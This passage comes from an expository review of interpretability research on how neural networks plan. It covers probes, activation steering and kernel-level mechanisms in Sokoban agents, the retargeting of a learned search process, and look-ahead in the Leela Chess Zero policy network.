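The probes also helped to rule out that the network stores its plan as a list of moves. If it did, a probe should be able to read each of the agent's next ten actions. Probes with access to a layer's entire cell state, and 64 times as many parameters as the 1×1 probes, did only somewhat better at this than probes on the board. The network instead stores something like a map of arrows. The map doesn't specify which box the agent will push first, so it falls short of the full sequence of actions that Bush and colleagues' definition of a plan requires. In the other network, Taufeeque and colleagues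 could read which box the agent would push next with an F1 of 74%, so that network does hold some information about the order.

### Watching a plan form

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually joined into paths from boxes to targets. Often they formed a complete solution within the first few steps. The errors were mostly in the parts of the agent's own path where it wasn't pushing a box, which suggests that the network first plans where the boxes should go and then plans the agent's other movements to fit.

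The drawings show paths growing from one tick to the next, some from a box towards a target and others from a target back towards a box. The two kinds can meet in the middle, and several paths may grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which explores from the start and the goal at once, except that an ordinary search program extends one path at a time, while a convolution updates every square together.

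The planned paths also change between ticks. In one level, the arrows at the first tick showed the upper-left box going down a short corridor to the central target. That push would have blocked the agent's way to another box, and over the following ticks the arrows changed to show a longer route. In another level, two boxes had paths to the leftmost target, which was the only one the upper box could reach. By the fifth tick, the lower box had a path to a different target. These revisions are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, which is the second of the three conditions for planning.

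The drawings come from selected levels, many of which the researchers built to make such changes visible, but they also measured an average over 1,000 levels. They held the agent still for five steps and probed after each of the 15 ticks. The probes' scores rose steadily for both concepts at all three layers. The probes were scored against what the agent later did, so the map at the fifteenth tick predicted its behaviour better than the map at the first. This is hard to explain unless the network used the extra time to settle where boxes would go as well as to register the board.

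Results were similar for the network trained on images. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the paths in its map became longer and more accurate with each thinking step, and that the probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. When the agent began pacing in a loop, the map's F1 was 51%, against 68% at the same point in levels where the agent was not looping. It then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. The low starting score fits the idea that the agent paces when its plan is poor. The faster improvement is less informative, since a worse plan has more room to improve and the researchers matched the steps only by timing.

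Bush and colleagues used unusual levels to test how general the process is. On boards without an agent, where no move is possible, the symbolic network still formed paths from boxes to targets, though in some cases they later vanished for unexplained reasons. It also formed workable paths for five or six boxes after training only on levels with four. When a new wall blocked a path, the network rerouted it. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in three of the five published examples and kept the old route in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as finished. A procedure that compared all the available routes at every step would have found the shorter one each time.

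The two groups disagree about whether this process is search. Taufeeque and colleagues use the word only for a process that generates several plans, predicts their outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. They accept that their network has a plan and improves it, but conclude, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in this sense. They looked for a record of each plan's value and found none. They also found that the benefit from thinking time didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in a level. However, failing to find a value with one type of probe is weak evidence that none exists, and DRC might search with a different rule of thumb from the one they gave A*. Equally, a revised path doesn't prove that the network predicted an outcome and assigned it a low value, because the same revision would appear if arrows faded wherever a route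 was blocked.

### Steering the agent through its plan

Bush and colleagues then tested whether changing the map changes the agent's behaviour. A 1×1 probe has a vector of 32 numbers for each value. They chose a square and a new value for it, then added that value's vector to the cell state at that square.

The researchers did this in 200 levels with a short and a long path to the area with the boxes, and in another 200 where one box had a short and a long route to its target. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight orientations. Without intervention, the agent took the shorter option. The researchers marked the squares of the short route "never" at every step. They also marked the first square of the long route with the direction that led along it, until the agent or box had moved there. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used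 random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on average, but their results varied widely. In the path levels, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points over five attempts, so some random vectors must have worked often and others hardly at all. Disturbing the short route is evidently sometimes enough to stop the agent taking it. Vectors for a wrong direction would have been a stricter comparison, but the probe vectors were still much more reliable than the random ones in every row.

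Two observations suggest that the edits, which mark squares "never" at every step, do more than make the agent avoid those squares when it reaches them. After an edit, the arrows on squares that the researchers had not touched changed to form a path along the long route. When the researchers left out the "never" marks and edited only the long route, they could still steer boxes fairly often, although steering the agent's own path became much harder.

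Edits could also help the agent. It solved none of 200 blocked-corridor levels unaided, but solved the vast majority when given enough thinking steps. Edits that marked the corridor's entrance as a square the agent would later step onto, or marked the box to be pushed out of the way, let it solve many of these levels without the extra steps, so supplying part of the plan had an effect similar to letting the agent compute it.

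Taufeeque and colleagues put the image network to a harder test, with edits at ordinary moments in difficult levels where no second route lay ready. Their edit raises the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set level α and changes the activations h as little as possible:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

where p is the probe's vector for that direction. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. Editing a box's direction changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. The box often resisted pushes that would have left it stuck, and when the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without such a result, the figure rose to 82.5%. Editing the agent's direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% on the more generous count.

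The last result seems to conflict with the 90–99% that Bush and colleagues achieved with the agent's path. The networks, levels and edits all differ, so it is unclear which difference matters. Plausibly, the agent's path follows from the plan for the boxes. In the handcrafted levels, both paths lead to the same pushes, so the agent can easily switch between them. On a hard level, the next push usually determines where the agent must stand, and the box plan overrides an arrow pointing elsewhere. The image network also tended to recover once the edits stopped, forming a better plan and following it.

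### When the plans appear in training

If the network uses extra thinking time to improve its maps, the maps and the benefit from extra time should develop together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the symbolic network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps. Copies with clearer maps gained more from the extra time. Copies whose maps improved more over the 15 ticks also tended to gain more, which matches the hypothesis more closely.

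Many things improve early in training, though, so any two of them will be correlated. In the image network, the gain from forced thinking time grew mainly during the first 70 million steps. After about 200 million, it held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to time its own pauses on medium levels. The benefit of forced thinking time therefore doesn't simply measure how well a network plans.

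### Where the plan is

Both concepts can be read from all three layers of the symbolic network, and edits at any of the three can redirect the agent, so the plan is not confined to one layer. Each piece of the plan is stored in the cells for the square it concerns, and the network's repeated computation refines it. The maze network's direction channels, by contrast, hold only the mouse's next move.

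The box plan is easiest to read in layer 2 and easiest to change in layer 3. In the blocked-corridor levels, marking the entrance for the agent worked very well in layer 2, but marking the box for a push in that layer worked no better than a random edit. In layer 3, the box mark worked much better than the agent mark. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and updates the boxes' routes in layer 3. This inference is tentative because the layers feed into each other at every tick, so an edit to one soon affects the rest.

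DRC networks of other shapes support the general answer. A version with one layer and nine ticks held both concepts in its only layer. In a version with nine layers and one tick, probes could clearly read the box plan only in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's path only in layers 8 and 9. Edits to the box plan worked best at layer 6, although the probes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8. Layer 8 may hold a copy of the plan that the network no longer revises.

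Taufeeque and colleagues also showed that the agent depends little on the fully connected layers at the end of its network. They removed these layers and chose each action using simple probes on the third layer, combined over the whole board. The rest of the network can process a board of any size. The modified agent solved 221 of 486 levels within its usual size and 64 of 484 in which both sides were longer than 10 squares. It also solved zigzag corridors on boards up to 15×15, but failed from 16×16 upwards, however much computation time it was given.

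### A network without memory and a game without boxes

DRC has one cell per square and time to iterate, which suits Sokoban unusually well, so the result might not extend to other networks. Bush and colleagues therefore trained a plain residual network with 24 blocks and no memory. Probes for box directions improved up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's path improved up to about the sixteenth. In two of four published levels, the arrows formed a complete box plan by the tenth block. The network seems to use successive blocks much as DRC uses successive ticks.

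Edits to this network worked best at the first block, where the probes were less accurate than at later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that an early draft of the plan is easier to redirect because later blocks build on it. They had to multiply the probe vectors by four to get these results, which moves the activations further from their normal range, and they call the evidence preliminary. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that their residual network has a plan representation that affects its behaviour.

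The evidence from a second game, Mini PacMan, is weaker. The agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and special pills let it eat the ghosts for a while. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on 13×13 mazes and at first found little sign of the agent approach concept. They then found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps. The predicted squares tended to form connected paths, often to a pill or an edible ghost. But the researchers chose 16 steps by experimenting after their first concept failed, the probes' scores were fairly low, and they did not report steering the agent. They think the probes pick up something correlated with the agent's real plan, which seems to have no fixed length.

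### The same question put to AI agents

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI systems could rediscover the findings of Bush and colleagues. They used Station, a simulated research community in which six language-model agents choose their own topics, run experiments and publish papers for each other. The researchers supplied the game and a trained agent, switched off web access, and asked whether Sokoban agents form internal plans and how those plans guide behaviour. They had divided the findings into 11 parts beforehand, and a language model judged which parts appeared in the final reports.

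Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 parts, or 76%. It did best on the probing results and less well on how plans form and on steering the agent. Two other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19%, largely because they chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start. When Du and Chung removed the features that discourage Station's agents from abandoning a line of work, recovery fell to 58%, with the largest drop in the steering results.

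This is not an independent replication, because the Station agents analysed a network that the experimenters gave them and Chung is an author of both papers. The score measures agreement with the published findings, so a sound result that contradicted them would have counted as a miss. The language models, all released in 2026, may also have been trained on the 2025 paper. But Station missed a finding stated in that paper's abstract, that the Sokoban agent plans from both ends, so its reports were probably not recited from memory. The experiment is modest evidence that others can find the two concepts in a trained agent without being told what to look for.

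The study by Taufeeque and colleagues comes closer to a replication, because they found the same kind of plan in a separately trained network with different input, and their edits worked on standard levels. It isn't fully independent either, because they adapted their probes from Bush and colleagues, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both studies.

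## The planning procedure in the Sokoban agent's weights

Probes can track how the Sokoban agent's map of future moves improves, but they don't show which computation lengthens a path or drops a bad one. To find that computation, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Interpreting learned search*, 2025) studied the weights of the image network from the 2024 study. They examined every channel to guess its purpose, read the kernels (the filters that connect channels) and tested their guesses by editing the network. They also tried pruning, automated circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders, none of which worked well.

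### A channel for each direction

The network's three layers have 32 channels each, 96 in total.

| Group | Channels | What the activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares that a box will leave in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares that the agent will leave in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move |
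| Next action, over the whole grid | 4 | The same move, copied to every square |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The box, agent and combined groups make up the 59 path channels. If a box is to go right twice and then down, a "right" channel is active on the first two squares of its route and a "down" channel on the third. The network can then find the next push from the channel that is active on the box's current square. Some channels indicate a direction with strongly negative values. Many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, which the researchers corrected for.

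The network has short-term channels for roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for about 10 to 50 steps ahead, so it can store two directions for the same square, which a single set of arrows could not. Suppose one box will cross a square going right, and another will cross it later going down. The later push is stored in a long-term "down" channel while the active short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the first box has left the square, the "right" mark disappears and the "down" mark moves into the short-term channel. The map therefore contains a rough order of events, which Bush and colleagues' arrows did not show.

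Taufeeque and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the channels predict movement. Here, AUC is the chance that a square where the move will happen has a stronger activation than one where it won't. The short-term box channels scored above 95% for the next 10 steps, and the long-term channels scored close to that for later steps.

### How the marks spread

At each tick, a layer updates its memory c and its output h from four gates, i, j, f and o:

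c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j,  h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

Each gate applies 3×3 kernels to the encoded picture, to the output of another layer and to the layer's own previous output. The researchers replaced parts of this calculation with their averages to see which mattered. Replacing the memory carried over from the previous move lowered performance by 21.3%, and replacing f lowered it by 2.7%. Replacing i, j, o or h left the network unable to solve any level. The calculation is therefore approximately h = o ⊙ tanh(μ + i ⊙ j), where μ is a constant, and most of the plan passes from tick to tick through h and the kernels that read it.

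A small board shows what those kernels do. On it, @ is the agent, B is a box, T is the target, # and W are walls, and the other characters are open floor.

```
# # # # # # #
# . . . . . #
# @ B 1 2 3 W
# # # # 4 # #
# # # # T # #
# # # # # # #
```

The solution is to push the box right twice, walk round to the square above 2 and push the box down twice. A third push to the right would leave it stuck in the corner at 3. This example uses made-up timing and strengths, and follows only the "right" and "down" marks on the lettered and numbered squares.

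| Round | "Right" marks | "Down" marks | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 4 | The encoder starts one segment at the box and one at the target |
| 1 | B, 1 | 2, 4 | Both segments grow in a straight line |
| 2 | B, 1, 2 | 2, 4 | Square 2 has two conflicting marks |
| 3 | B, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | The stronger "right" mark suppresses "down" on square 2 |
| 4 | B, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | The segment runs into W, which becomes negative |
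| 5 | B, 1, 2 | 4 | The negative value spreads back and removes the mark on 3 |
| 6 | B, 1 | 2, 4 | It weakens "right" on square 2, and "down" returns from 4 |

The segment from the target grows backwards. A "down" push from 4 reaches T, so the first mark goes on 4, and a "down" push from 2 reaches 4, so the next goes on 2. On square 2, each mark weakens the other:

new right = max(0, right − 0.8 × down)

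new down = max(0, down − 0.8 × right)

If "right" starts at 0.8 and "down" at 0.5, the new values are 0.4 and 0. By round 6, the negative value from the wall has reduced "right" to, say, 0.1, while "down" has risen back to 0.5. The same rule now gives 0 for "right" and 0.42 for "down". Square 1 keeps its "right" mark because the "down" mark on square 2 supports it across the turn. The finished route is right, right, down, down.

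Taufeeque and colleagues found weights corresponding to each of these steps. When they merged the encoder's convolutions with the kernels that read its output, they got 9×9 kernels that detect boxes and targets up to four squares away, so the first segment of a path can be several squares long. Plan-extension kernels then lengthen it. Some carry a mark straight on, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and others pass it into a channel for a different direction. The kernels for going straight have larger weights, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight. The encoder and the target channels supply negative values that stop paths at walls, boxes and targets.

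The same extension kernels also prune paths, because they carry negative values as readily as positive ones. In a 20×20 level, the segment growing back from the target continued straight at a junction, turned at a wall and then hit a second wall. A negative value spread back from the second wall and weakened the original direction at the junction, so the path took the other branch and met the segment coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network drew a route through that wall.

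The winner-takes-all mechanism, in which one direction suppresses another, operates only among short-term channels, so plans for later moves can coexist with it. In a test level with two equally good routes to the target, the "down" channel won because its kernel reinforces it slightly more than the "right" channel's kernel reinforces that channel. Setting the kernels between the two channels to zero left both routes active.

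The network turns a box's route into moves by copying the route into the agent channels, shifted to the squares where the agent must stand to push. The agent channels extend their own paths from the agent to the box. Four more channels pick out the direction marked at the agent's current square, and a pooling step spreads it over the whole grid so the output layers can use it. After the move, the encoder's response to the new image cancels the mark the agent has just used.

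### Does the network depend on these channels?

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing what they have built up over several moves should hurt the agent's performance more than doing the same to the other channels. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations that a group of channels carried over at each move with those the network would have had if it had started from an empty memory and processed only the previous picture. This keeps what the channels compute in the short term but removes anything older.

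Erasing the older contents of all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing those of the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. To control for group size, the test was repeated on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the drop was 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of what the network needs to remember. The test does not measure what the other channels contribute within a move. Eight of them hold the next action, which changes from move to move, so the network had little use for their older contents.

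The researchers also edited channels according to their labels at 10,000 moments in ordinary play and counted how often they could change the agent's action.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, over the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
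| Earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The top two rows confirm which channels deliver the action but give little evidence about planning, because those channels come after the plan. For boxes, the channel labels are only slightly better than the probes, and the margins of error overlap. The improvement is large for the agent's own path, but the edits still fail almost half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute these failures to cases where the agent was pushing a box and its movement followed from the box's path.

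They also tested pruning beyond the single example. In 512 levels, they found moments when a path's activation fell by more than half in one step after the activation on a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making that square's activation positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They point out that negative values in short-term channels also help to choose between directions and to avoid getting boxes stuck, which is plausible. Pruning alone therefore explains only about half of the sudden drops in the channels that control the next few moves.

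### Repairing the planner on larger boards

The account also led to a repair for a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where the network's paths fade before they connect. The network failed on zigzag levels above 15×15, as the 2024 study had found, and it solved the level with the blocked branch at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40.

If each extension keeps 80% of a mark's strength, about 1% is left after 20 squares. If the kernels were 1.2 times as strong, each extension would keep 96%, and about 44% would be left after 20 squares. At 1.4 times, each extension would multiply the mark's strength by 1.12, and weak marks everywhere would grow until they reached their limit.

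These percentages are invented, but the network behaved in much the same way. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the blocked-branch level up to 40×40. When they used 1.4 instead, its plan for the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

The repair is good evidence that fading paths caused the failures. It is less specific evidence for the plan-extension kernels, because the researchers scaled all the kernels that read the hidden state, including those of channels they couldn't label. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well.

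### What the weights don't yet explain

The 21 unlabelled channels make up more than a fifth of the network. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that they affect the action only through the short-term path channels, because several of those predict the next action with an AUC above 99%. The unlabelled channels could still influence which plan the network forms. The researchers call them heuristics and report that they seem to matter more on difficult levels.

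The boundary between the labelled and unlabelled channels is also less sharp than the table suggests. The researchers used a linear formula to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the later moves of the boxes and agent. The average correlation was 66% for box channels, 51% for agent channels, 48% for combined channels and 40% for unlabelled channels. The last figure fell to 16% when the formula used only the board, so the unlabelled channels also seem to carry information about future moves. The researchers regard these correlations as lower bounds, since a linear formula can't capture a plan that develops over time or includes rejected alternatives.

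The clear pattern in which a mark moves one square along its direction comes from averaging many kernels. Most individual kernels in the published set that connects the "down" channels to each other don't show it. The average may still describe their joint effect, but it doesn't capture everything the weights do.

Several habits of the agent remain unexplained:

- Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other.
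- The agent sometimes makes part of one box's journey, moves another box and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers don't know how it decides when to switch.
- Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change which plan wins even when this has no bearing on which is best.

The switching is the most serious gap in the account, because Sokoban is hard mainly when boxes get in each other's way. The account explains how a route for one box avoids a wall, but not how the network detects that a legal route for one box would cut the agent off from another. The network that Bush and colleagues studied could detect this when given enough time.

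These findings come from one trained network. In the 2025 version, Taufeeque and colleagues are fairly confident that other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban learn the same procedure, because several groups have trained agents that perform similarly and benefit from extra computation. They acknowledge that they can't prove this and that another type of network might learn something different.

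### Is a strong path a good path?

The researchers compare the network with ordinary search programs, which have four parts in common.

| Part | In a search program | In the Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| State | A complete position for each situation considered | Separate marks for each box's route |
| Transition model | Rules that give the next position | Kernels that mark the next square on a path |
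| Choice of what to explore | A rule such as distance travelled plus estimated distance left | Straight on first, then turns, with some unexplained preferences |
| Choice of plan | A value for each outcome | The strength of the marks |

The last row is the most contentious. The case for calling the strength a value is that the network uses it to choose between routes, and that information about a poor outcome at the end of a path travels back to the junction where the routes split. A search program similarly passes a poor outcome back up its tree of moves.

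But the activation's strength doesn't estimate the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a level where one route to the target is 13 squares long and the other 7. They started the network with all but the last two squares of each route already drawn. The network completed both and kept the longer one, even though its six extra pushes would reduce the reward by 0.6 points. The longer route's straight final stretch had brought a stronger activation to the target. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network kept the short one.

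In ordinary play the network usually takes the shorter route without measuring either one, because paths grow at a steady rate and the shorter one connects first. The researchers conclude that the network's learned value differs from the training reward, though in harmless ways. One could equally conclude that the network doesn't estimate value here and just takes the first path to connect, which tends to be the better route.

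The plan and its rating are also the same activations, so the network can only represent a badly rated path faintly. This may be why the 2024 study found no separate record of each plan's value when it looked for one. Garriga-Alonso had hypothesised in an early talk on the project, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, that candidate plans inside a network come with evaluations that probes could detect.

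The second of Bush and colleagues' conditions is that an agent evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. For a single box, the evidence largely satisfies this condition. The network extends a path to a square that the box would reach, detects a wall there and withdraws the path. It is still unclear whether the network predicts consequences that involve several boxes, because it never builds a complete representation of the board as it would be after a push.

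The claim became narrower between the two versions of the paper. The full title of the 2025 version refers to finding "a transition model and value function". *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the version published by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), describes the kernels in its abstract as representing "part of a learned transition model", calls the algorithm "planning-like" and does not mention a value function. The narrower claim fits the evidence better. The kernels show directly that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, but a complete model would also have to cover whether the agent can get behind the box, which the rule for extending a path doesn't check.

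The 2025 version also says that the network settles the question of whether an agentic mesa-optimiser can exist. The conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, repeat this claim but say the network has only "sort of a value function". The 2024 study had concluded, with low confidence, that the same network doesn't search. The new findings about pruning and competition between paths give good reason to revise that view. How far to revise it depends on whether a mesa-optimiser must score outcomes or only select among plans by some standard.

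### Where the goal enters, and whether it could be replaced

According to the slides, the group wants to be able to tell reliably whether a network is an optimiser and "what its true goal is". *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), the group's announcement of the earlier Sokoban study, also proposes detecting mesa-optimisers automatically and modifying their goals or planning procedures.

A related proposal is to "retarget the search", which John Wentworth (2025) still lists in *The Plan* as the last step of his plan for AI alignment. If a trained system contains a general search process that accepts a goal as an input, researchers could find that input, find the system's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, and connect the two. This would replace whatever goal the system got from training without changing its search process or knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose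 the right goal.

The goal of getting boxes onto targets enters the Sokoban network through how it processes the red pixels that mark targets, and no single component stores it. The encoder starts backward paths from these pixels, and the target channels stop forward paths when they reach a target. One channel in the second layer combines targets with boxes and the agent's future squares. According to the researchers' notes, ablating this channel had an effect on 18 of 20 levels. If the network received a target signal for some other square, the planning procedure should draw a path to that square in the same way.

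Sending boxes to different squares would be a modest kind of retargeting, like moving the mouse by editing channel 55, and it would be just as unclear whether the edit had changed a goal or only a belief about where the targets are. To change the goal itself, one could alter the encoder's weights so that backward paths start from squares of a new colour instead of red ones. If the agent then delivered boxes to the new squares as reliably as it does to targets, its planner would be separable from its goal at least to that extent. Taufeeque and colleagues report no such experiment. Their interventions changed the plan or the strength of the kernels, but not the targets.

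The edit would have to be made in many places, because kernels in all three layers read the picture directly at every tick and the target channels hold further copies. If some of these still responded to red squares, the old and new targets would compete.

Other goals would not fit this planner. A goal of keeping boxes away from targets gives no square from which to start a backward path. A goal of disturbing as few boxes as possible would require comparing whole plans, and the researchers have found no mechanism for that. The planner can pursue a wider range of goals than the maze solver described in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which only connects two marked squares, but those goals still have the form "bring boxes to these places".

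Critics of the proposal doubt that capable systems will contain a search process that works equally well for any goal. Efficient search depends on heuristics, and training will adapt these to the goal it rewards. For example, a chess engine whose goal was changed from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible could not use its tables of won endgames. Defenders reply that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a destination is a useful guide whatever the destination is.

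The Sokoban network seems to contain both weights that would work for any goal and weights that may work only for the goal it was trained on. Its extension kernels encode how boxes move, which would be the same for any target. The tendency of paths to grow towards targets is useful for a new goal only if it depends on the same target signal that researchers edit to retarget the network. The unlabelled channels could contain either kind of weight, so the success of retargeting may depend on them, and they are the part of the network that researchers understand least.

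The researchers also knew the rules of Sokoban and the reward, so they could look for channels that track boxes and targets. They would not have this advantage with a more general system. Finding where a known goal enters a network is easier than discovering an unknown goal. Garriga-Alonso had planned to approach the harder problem by building toy models with a known reward inside them and checking whether interpretability probes could recover it.

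### Goal misgeneralisation remains untested here

Taufeeque and colleagues hope that identifying a model's goal directly will let researchers monitor and correct goal misgeneralisation, but they report no test for it in this agent. They tested the agent's capabilities on larger boards, and when the original network failed there, its paths had faded before connecting, which is a capability failure. The preference for whichever path connects first is closer to a proxy, since it normally selects the shorter path but doesn't in the altered starting state. But the researchers had to write that state into the network themselves, and both paths bring the box to the right target.

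A proper test would need training levels that leave the goal ambiguous, like the mazes with cheese in the corner. One could train a DRC agent on levels where every target touches the outer wall, then move the targets to the middle of the board. The network receives an extra input that marks the edge of the board, so it could learn to start backward paths from squares beside the edge instead of from targets. If it then pushed boxes competently to the edge and left the targets empty, its goal would have misgeneralised. The error should be visible in the kernels that start its paths before anyone moves a target, because they would respond to the edge, whereas the present network's kernels respond to red pixels.

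## Look-ahead in chess networks and language-model agents

The Sokoban agent can work on a plan over several moves because its network carries activations from one move to the next. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, has no such memory. It makes one pass through 15 layers for each position, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass.

The full engine combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out continuations and uses the network to choose which ones to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network without the search. A bot using a slightly smaller version of the network, also without search, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

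The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and each layer updates the lists in two steps. First, 24 attention heads move information between squares, and then a feed-forward network processes each square separately. To update square i, a head gives every square j a weight

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

where the head computes the vectors q and k from the activations at each square. (Leela adds another learned term to the products, which doesn't matter here.) The head then adds up information from all the squares in proportion to their weights. Each head has 64 × 64, or 4,096, weights for a given board. Unlike a 3×3 filter, it can carry information from one end of the board to the other in a single step.

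A move's score depends only on the final activations at its starting and target squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store future moves on the squares those moves use.

Leela's training encouraged look-ahead more directly than that of the mouse or the Sokoban agent. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network that plays against itself with the help of search, while its policy learns to predict the moves the search chooses. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned in the same way from searches by an earlier model. Each search follows the exact rules of chess and typically takes hundreds of network evaluations, and the policy has to predict the result in one. Look-ahead in Leela is therefore weak evidence that reward alone would produce it.

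### Future moves in the middle layers

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the first player's next one after the opponent's reply. In their main example, White first moves a knight to g6, which only makes sense because of the third move. A black pawn has to capture the knight, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

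"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" selects puzzles where rules of thumb would probably fail. It keeps only those in which Leela gives each of the player's moves in the solution a probability of at least 50% and a much weaker network gives each of them at most 10%. The weaker network must also give the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remain. In 83% of them the opponent captures the piece that just moved, compared with 47% before the filtering, so sacrifices are heavily over-represented.

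For activation patching, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each board, for instance by removing a pawn. They chose alterations that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that a simple rule would not capture why the change mattered. They then patched activations one square and one layer at a time.

At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The table shows where in the network each effect appears, with layers numbered from 0 to 14.

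| Finding | Layers |
|---|---|
| Patching the altered square has the largest effect | Early layers |
| Patching the third move's target square has an unusually large effect | Middle layers, especially 10 and 11 |
| One head carries information from the third move's target to the first's | 12 |
| Patching the first move's target square has the largest effect | After 12 |
| Heads follow the moves of particular pieces | Spread over all 15 |
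| A probe predicts the third move best | After 12 |

Patching L12H12, the head in the third row, had a much larger effect than patching any of the other 359 heads. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight links the target squares of the first and third moves. Setting only this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The head seems to bring information about a later move back to the square of the move the network has to choose now.

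Another 78 heads have attention patterns that resemble the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's target square. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. These heads could compute what the piece would attack from that square, so this result is the best evidence that the network evaluates a future move by its consequences.

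The probe scores each square y as a possible target of the third move by combining its activations with those at the first move's target square, t₁:

P(y) ∝ exp(h_yᵀUᵀV h_t₁)

where U and V are learned matrices. Its accuracy reached 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece comes from.

The 92% figure applies to puzzles that Leela solves and where the opponent's reply is easy to predict, so it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. All the effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square. In those, the key weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined, so part of the mechanism may be specialised for sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and don't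 claim that the network compares several.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Probes predicted the seventh move's target square with low accuracy, though still better than probes on a random network. The paper's claim that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead therefore refers to the furthest move about which Cruz could detect any information.

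How strongly the future squares matter depends on the pattern of moves. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a "112" puzzle, the opponent captures on the square of the first move and the third move lands on a different square, while in a "123" puzzle all three squares differ. L12H12 is the most important head in 112 puzzles, but patching any single head has little effect in 123 puzzles. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. In longer lines without a checkmate, L12H17, another head in the same layer, seems to matter more.

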